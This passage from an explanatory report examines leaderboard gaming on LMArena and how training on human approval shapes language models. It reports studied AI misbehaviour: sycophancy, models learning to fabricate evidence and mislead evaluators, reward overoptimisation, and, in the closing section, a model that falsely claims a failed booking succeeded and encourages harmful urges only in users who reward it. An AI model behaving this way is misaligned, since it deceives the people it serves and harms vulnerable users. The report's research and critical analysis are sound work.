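The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The researchers consider this a low estimate of the possible gain, because they did not try to find the best mixture and large companies have far more Arena data.

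LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. ArenaHard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the null model's result on AlpacaEval showed that a high correlation among ordinary models does not guarantee that a score still measures the same thing once someone optimises for it.

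The cause of the gain is also unclear. If the Arena samples included answers from stronger models, the small model may have improved partly by imitating those answers, as well as by adapting to Arena's kind of prompt. MMLU is a narrow test, since a model could become more useful in conversation without getting more multiple-choice questions right. The experiment is decent evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but weak evidence that it makes a model worse at other tasks.

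### Models that Arena stopped showing

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten or fewer matches between early March and late April 2025, so Arena had in practice stopped showing most public models. By their count, 89% of open-source models and 87.8% of open-weight models were retired or inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

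That is a modest gap, but removing any model can distort a ranking when users' questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is unusually good at Russian but left the site in 2023 keeps a score based almost entirely on other languages, and the Bradley–Terry model cannot adjust that score for the newer mix of prompts.

The researchers simulated this with four models and 2,000 matches, changing the main type of task halfway through. Removing one model at the halfway point changed the order of all four. But they had made the models' abilities differ sharply between tasks. One model beat the removed one 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation shows that removals can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't show how much they have affected Arena's.

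### What LMArena agreed to change

LMArena announced three changes in response to the study. It would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, explain its rules for retiring models and mark the retired ones, and label some new scores as provisional.

The last change concerns votes from private testing, which Arena used to count toward the 2,000 a model needed to join the leaderboard. A model's first public score could therefore consist of the same votes that had led its developer to choose it. If a developer tests ten identical copies with 2,000 votes each, the best one scores about 12 points too high by chance. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the error to about 6 points, and another 18,000 reduce it to about 1. LMArena is right that the error shrinks as votes accumulate, but it is largest at launch, when companies advertise their rank.

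The new rule marks a model's score as provisional only if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and the score stays provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after release.

The researchers had asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, suggesting three. LMArena included neither change in its plans. It says it publishes results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its ranking the experimental Maverick second.

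LMArena also argued that this policy stops developers from reporting the highest score they got in testing. The answer disappointed Willison because a developer can still test dozens of variants, release the top scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. He added that those scores would have helped people judge how well each company was doing at building useful models.

### Clones on the public leaderboard

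Publishing every score would not entirely solve the problem, because a developer can also benefit from publicly releasing near-identical models. This copying works by giving the developer more chances at a lucky score, unlike strategic nomination. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses it mathematically.

Hays and colleagues assume conditions that favour Arena's method: voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and the only problem is that this number is limited. They also assume that each developer wants first place in a ranking it cares about, such as one of all models or only of cheap or open-weight ones.

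Adding a clone then gives the developer another chance at first place, but it also gives every model a new opponent, which can raise or lower scores. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect shrinks as the number of models and the number of votes per pair grow. Once both numbers are large enough, a developer gains on average by adding another copy of any model that has a real chance of coming first but isn't certain to.

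If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one developer enters ten copies of its model while the others still enter one each, it has ten of the nineteen models and a 53% chance of winning.

For a more realistic estimate, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. A single clone raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialised rankings such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text ranking. Models gained most in crowded parts of the table and little at the very top or bottom. Cloning would therefore help a company already competing for first place overall less than it helped the models with the largest gains.

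### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a scoring rule called You-Rank-We-Rank (YRWR), in which each developer also ranks its own models. Arena would calculate scores as usual, then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, and luck gives one 1510 points and the other 1490. Under the current method, the developer's best score is 1510. Under YRWR, the developer had to say beforehand which copy was better. If it named the copy that got 1510, it keeps that score, but if it named the other, both copies get 1490. Because the copies are identical, each outcome is equally likely, and the developer's best score averages 1500, the same as with one copy.

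Arena would not need to detect clones, which a developer could disguise with small changes. In the simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average under YRWR, though a few models still rose by up to two places because of the new-opponent effect. The final rankings were also more accurate than Arena's, provided developers knew roughly how their own models compared.

Developers may have reasons to lie about that order. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one with a good chance of leading the open-weight ranking. If it ranks them honestly and the closed model has bad luck, the open model's score falls too. The company might therefore put the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each ranking. This removes the incentive, but the order of the same two models could then differ between rankings.

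A bigger obstacle is that Arena keeps adding models. A developer could enter one clone, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues leave that problem for future work. They think private testing could help developers learn how to rank their own models. It would not distort the public ranking as long as Arena counted only votes cast after release.

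### When Arena sells evaluations

The dispute over private testing began before Arena started selling evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. Those sales create a conflict of interest similar to that of credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. Payment could influence rankings even if Arena altered no votes, because Arena also decides how many variants a customer may test, how often each model appears and when to retire it, all of which affect rankings.

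*The Leaderboard Illusion* objected in 2025 that volunteers' free feedback mainly benefited commercial developers. The objection is stronger now that the company charges for evaluations based on that feedback. A customer may learn what voters dislike about an unreleased model and fix it before launch, while an academic lab that can't pay has to release its model to find out.

AutoEval, Arena's automatic predictor of votes, could make it even easier to select the highest-scoring version. Testing 27 variants with 2,000 votes each takes 54,000 human votes. If developers could get automatic scores for unreleased versions, they could compare hundreds without waiting for votes. The scores would contain much less random noise, but choosing the highest of hundreds would favour versions that AutoEval overrates. Human votes after release would correct AutoEval's mistakes only where voters don't make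 the same ones.

LMArena responded to its critics in 2025 by saying that it applies the same testing policy to everyone and that larger companies submit more variants because they develop more models. According to The Decoder, it also pointed out that its source code and millions of user interactions are public.

Openness makes it easier to catch invented votes or a miscalculated score. It helps less with selection, because the public can't see the scores of variants that a company withdrew. The concern about paying customers so far rests on incentives, and none of the evidence from 2025 could show whether payment affects rankings. Arena could address much of that concern by basing public scores only on votes cast after release and stating beside each rank how many versions the developer had tested, whether with human votes or AutoEval.

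## What does training on approval do to a model?

A developer that tests 27 private variants and releases the top scorer is selecting among finished models. RLHF similarly selects among a model's possible answers, by making those the reward model scores highly more likely.

### How reward changes the odds of an answer

Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone, because a model that drifts too far can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. They also charge the model for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt, training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

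$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training hasn't changed the probabilities. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly change is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training change the model more.

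At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Apart from a constant that is the same for all answers, extra probability on $y$ is worth $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, where $r(y)$ is the reward. This value must therefore be equal for every answer, which gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales.

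In the cold-medicine example, suppose the starting model gives the flattering wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80%. If 73% of raters prefer the wrong answer, its reward is one unit higher than the correct answer's. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, and the wrong answer's share rises from 20% to about 65%. The share would rise to 40% with $\beta = 1$ and to 93% with $\beta = 0.25$.

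A 73% majority among raters can therefore turn an occasional mistake into the usual answer. If the model had given the wrong answer 1% of the time before training, the same training would have raised that rate to only 7%. If the raters had preferred the correct answer by the same margin, the wrong one would have fallen from 20% to about 3%.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

The formula takes the reward as given, but a reward model only estimates what people prefer, and its estimates get less reliable as answers differ more from those it was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, measured how quickly this becomes a problem.

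Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because their experiment would have needed a huge number of human comparisons. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the answers' true quality.

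The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. True quality followed this law:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

$R$ is the average score from the large reward model, with the starting model's score set to zero. $d$ is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both are constants fitted to the results, so this $\beta$ is different from the penalty weight above.

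With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at $d = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance corresponds to a particular number of answers, $n$.

| Answers per prompt ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | True quality ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
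| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the law using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The return to zero lies far beyond that range. With these constants, a developer using best-of-$n$ would get most of the benefit from the first hundred answers and would lose little by overshooting.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and moves it much further from the starting point. Quality follows $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with its own fitted constants. It again rises and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

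Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart's law. Part of any high score is luck, as with the best of twenty noisy chatbots, so true quality rises more slowly than the score. True quality eventually falls, mostly because answers move outside the range the reward model learned from.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a small one. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was about the same with or without the KL penalty. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

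Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning law also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new law that also accounts for how much preference data the reward model learned from. It explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human raters.

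All three papers used an AI model to measure true quality, so their experiments can detect when a reward model fails to predict its labels, but not when the labels themselves are wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A = 1$ if an answer endorses the belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects it, and let $w = e^{r/\beta}$ be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. (Shapira and colleagues define $\beta$ the other way up, as the strength of training, but here it is still the penalty weight.)

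Before training, the model endorses the belief at a rate of $E[A]$, an average over the starting model's answers. After training the rate is $E[Aw]/E[w]$. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

$$\text{change in sycophancy} = \frac{E[Aw] - E[A]\,E[w]}{E[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, w)}{E[w]}$$

Because $E[w]$ is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement and $w$ are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. If a share $p$ of those answers agree, sycophancy changes by $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/E[w]$, where $m_1$ is the average $w$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among corrections. In the cold-medicine example, the change is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (7.39 - 1)/2.28$, or 0.45, which raises sycophancy from 20% to 65%.

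With gentle training, comparing the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections is enough to predict which will become more common. With harder training, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, and gentle training ($\beta = 5$) reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. But harder training ($\beta = 0.5$) raises agreement to 59%, when a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

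This result is little more than a rearrangement of the reweighting formula. The more useful half of the paper traces the reward back to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, then average them over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction when this average is positive and a lower one when it is negative.

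The average log-odds that raters prefer agreement can be negative even when agreement usually wins. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative because the tenth pair's log-odds are larger in magnitude than the other nine combined. When the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the sign of the average can mislead, but a bias toward agreement that is large compared with the error still produces a reward for agreement.

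To see how often reward models favor agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or an "Are you sure?" after the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-$n$ to an ordinary model's answers, sycophancy rose with $n$ on those prompts and fell on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

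This supports the theorem's direction well, although the best-of-$n$ result nearly follows from the method, because best-of-$n$ selects answers with the same kind of score used to sort the prompts. The 30–40% figure is more informative because it means the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, even when a user pushed for the wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

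$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the cold-medicine example, $\lambda = 0.5 \times \log 7.39 = 1$, which exactly cancels the flattering answer's lead and leaves that answer at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop sycophancy from rising, this changes the result of ordinary RLHF least. They did not test it, though earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a simpler penalty on agreement. In practice, the developer needs a reliable way to tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

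### How much raters favour agreement

According to the theorem, the raters' bias determines the outcome. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), looked for that bias in three collections of human preferences. It used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claim, and the model's grades matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

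| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (voters on their own prompts) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining pairs, which were the largest group in each dataset, both answers agreed with the user equally. Some of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

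Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple story that people like flattery and so teach it to models. That is fair as a claim about people, but even a weak preference can have a noticeable effect after training. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, Arena voters chose it about 59% of the time, which is a lead of 0.36 units of reward. If that lead applied to the flattering answer about the sachet, training at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise its probability from 20% to 34%.

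Arena's result on invalid moral claims also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it, while an independent rater may not. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the instructions to raters, so comparing them can't properly test the conjecture.

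Sycophancy can have sources other than human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge had instructions to play down those values. Giving models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

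### Wrong answers that people accept

A sycophantic model gets approval by agreeing with what the user already believes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training could also make a model's errors more convincing to people who had no stake in which answer was right and were paid to find it.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could read the passage as they did so. In the second task, a model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether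 each program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained with three rewards. Two were reward models for the passage questions, one based on earlier human judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests people tended to write. The table compares results on 250 questions per task before and after training.

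| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages: Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They weren't trying less hard after training, since they still used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs than before.

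Both the original model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. In one case it fabricated statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. After training, the model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

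Wen and colleagues had not trained these models to persuade. For comparison, they also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and evaluators accepted their wrong answers far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning.

### The replication of the passage experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether this was ordinary RLHF. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which, by GPT-4o's assessment, left 86–88% of the examples without the information needed to answer. The reward models received the question and the argument but none of the passage.

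Under those conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so training could improve little except how plausible the model's arguments were.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-vote version with a newer model, the full passages and a chance to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. When they kept the new model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text.

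Their replication covers only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluations. A model could become more accurate while its remaining errors became more convincing, and only human evaluators could reveal that. The programming experiment also had shortened inputs in about a third of its problems, and nobody has rerun it with the full text.

Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They point out that many developers without the budget of a leading lab also cut long inputs. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long document against every answer. The second point is good, and it will apply to more work as models take on longer tasks. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't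 mention either restriction.

The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF meets that condition. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and they accept that training on feedback from live users rather than paid annotators has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

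### Training a model to be warm

Raters and users often like a warm tone, and in principle a model could adopt one without changing its facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models do this. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites, without using RLHF or a reward model.

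The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across models and tasks was 7.4 points, although the paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30. The size of the gap also depended on what the user added to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
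|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Any emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A person who is sad and mistaken is probably among those who most need a correct answer. Standard tests would miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

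Several controls point to warmth itself as the likely cause of the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself cause the increase. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing the original models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

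The rewrites are a possible weak point, because Ibrahim and colleagues checked only a random sample of 50 against the originals. If GPT-4o softened corrections in a few of the thousands they didn't check, the models would have learned to soften corrections too. That would still matter to developers who make training data this way, but the damage would have come from the examples, and better examples could avoid it.

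Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into producing harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in how often models refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang got better results by training on examples in which the user is disagreeable and the model calms the situation while staying warm, which can teach a model to be kind without giving in.

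### When approval training makes a model better

Training on approval can also make models more accurate. Chandna and colleagues got their 23-point improvement with a reward model trained on people's general preferences, not on an answer key for the passages. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose before it fell. In the Arena votes on mathematics questions, people chose the right answer 74% of the time when only one was right. This corresponds to a reward about one unit higher for the right answer, enough to cut the probability of a wrong answer from 20% to 3% at $\beta = 0.5$.

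But raters don't do equally well on every question. Suppose they prefer the correct answer by one unit on 80% of questions and the wrong one by one unit on the other 20%, perhaps because those need specialist knowledge. Suppose also that the starting model is wrong 20% of the time on both kinds. The reweighting formula gives these results:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Wrong answers overall | Share of them on questions the raters misjudge |
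|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 19.0% | 98% |

Moderate training on approval makes the model more accurate, but heavier training reverses most of the gain. This happens even with a perfect reward model, because the error comes from the raters. The remaining mistakes become concentrated in questions where raters can't spot them. Approval rises with each row of the table, so a developer who tracked only approval would see no reason to stop training.

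The numbers are invented, but they show how RLHF can improve a model while making its errors harder to catch. The result depends on how hard the developer trains the model and how many questions the raters misjudge. Raters misjudge fewer questions when they have the full passage, more time or a way to run proper tests. Many developers also collect new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should delay over-optimisation, because the reward model keeps learning from the model's current answers. But if the same raters judge the same questions in the same hurry, the new comparisons will contain the same mistakes.

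## What happened when companies steered products by user feedback?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

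OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, is longer and describes the training and the tests.

### The thumbs-up reward

OpenAI trains its updates with several rewards at once, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

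A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The frank answer scores 0.5 points higher overall if the main reward has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher if the weights are equal. Under the reweighting formula with $\beta = 0.5$, a flattering answer that the model originally gave 20% of the time would fall to 8% with the 80% weighting and rise to 29% with equal weights.

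OpenAI hasn't published the real weights and calls its account an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the clicks. OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can fail.

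### Why the launch tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It also runs fixed tests and asks experienced staff to try the model.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
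| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to expert staff | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | – | None in the launch process |

Of the measures, the A/B test failed most clearly. It relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just added to training, so the training itself favored a good result. Users probably did like the new version, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as a reason to overrule the testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

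The testers came closest to catching the problem, although OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about the change in tone. A test comparing how readily the old and new versions agreed with users would have provided a measurement to support their unease. The neutral-prompt test, which checks whether a model abandons a correct fact under pressure, would have covered only part of the problem, because someone who plans to send a furious email to their boss may not have any facts wrong. A test also needs prompts in which users describe bad plans, to see whether the model encourages them.

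OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models mirroring their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when the A/B results looked good. This last change is the most important, because in April OpenAI had evidence against launching but gave more weight to the approval figures.

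Some of the other changes OpenAI planned still depend on approval, such as letting volunteers try some models early and giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Volunteers can explain a complaint in words, which is more informative than a click, but they may like flattery as much as anyone else.

### Meta's predictions of thumbs-up

Meta had meanwhile been training chatbots for entertainment and companionship, where continued use is much closer to the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. From the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran week-long A/B tests that measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly the average user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among people who used the characters at all.

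A week of A/B testing is too slow to guide each step of training, so Meta trained models to predict users' reactions to a single reply. Two looked promising, one predicting whether the user would give a thumbs-up and the other whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Both models' scores correlated strongly with those of Meta's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' preferences. Both also rose from version 7 to version 12, even though version 12 turned out to be the failure.

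Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the predictions unsafe to optimise directly:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows it. A chatbot that asks the person with the cold "how many tablets, and when?" may get no thumbs-up for its most useful reply, so training on thumbs favours wordy answers over questions.
- **Endings.** People tend to click at the end of a conversation, among the thank-yous and good-nights, so the predictor associates flattery with success.
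- **Different activities.** The ratio of positive to negative clicks differs between, say, romantic role-play and making images. A predictor can do well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- **Earlier mood.** The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, so a poor reply to a happy user can score well.

These biases matter most once training can raise the prediction by adding flattery or avoiding questions.

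### The failure of version 12

The table shows Meta's results around the time of the failure. Each win rate is the percentage of replies that the reward model scored higher than the previous version's. The first is for prompts from ordinary users, and the second is for prompts from internal testing. The engagement figures come from real users.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
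|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest predicted win rate on user prompts and the worst effect on engagement depth. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which training pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They then set a rule to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

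Their own figures give that threshold little support. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful. The 27-point gap between version 12's two win rates looks like a better warning, since no other version in the table had a gap above 11 points. But any threshold based on a single failure is partly a guess.

The paper doesn't state that Meta trained version 12 on predicted thumbs-up, so that version's failure is not clear evidence against the signal. Meta gave the failure and the four biases among its reasons for no longer using the predictions as a direct reward. Instead, it uses them to help choose training examples. Meta's models write several replies to a prompt, and the company ranks them partly by predicted thumbs-up and continuation, then keeps the top one if it scores well enough. This limits the damage because, as with best-of-$n$, Meta can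 only select from replies that its models already produce.

Gains in engagement did not reliably come with gains in capability. Between versions 8 and 14, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.4% to 58.7%, but accuracy on the programming test MBPP fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. The A/B tests also did not measure whether people were better off for spending more time with the characters.

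### Bad behaviour towards 2% of users

Averages over all users can hide harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users so that no real person received harmful advice. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. At first, every simulated user could be won over by bad behaviour.

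| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
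| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward the model for encouraging harmful urges, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful urges and behaved properly with everyone else.

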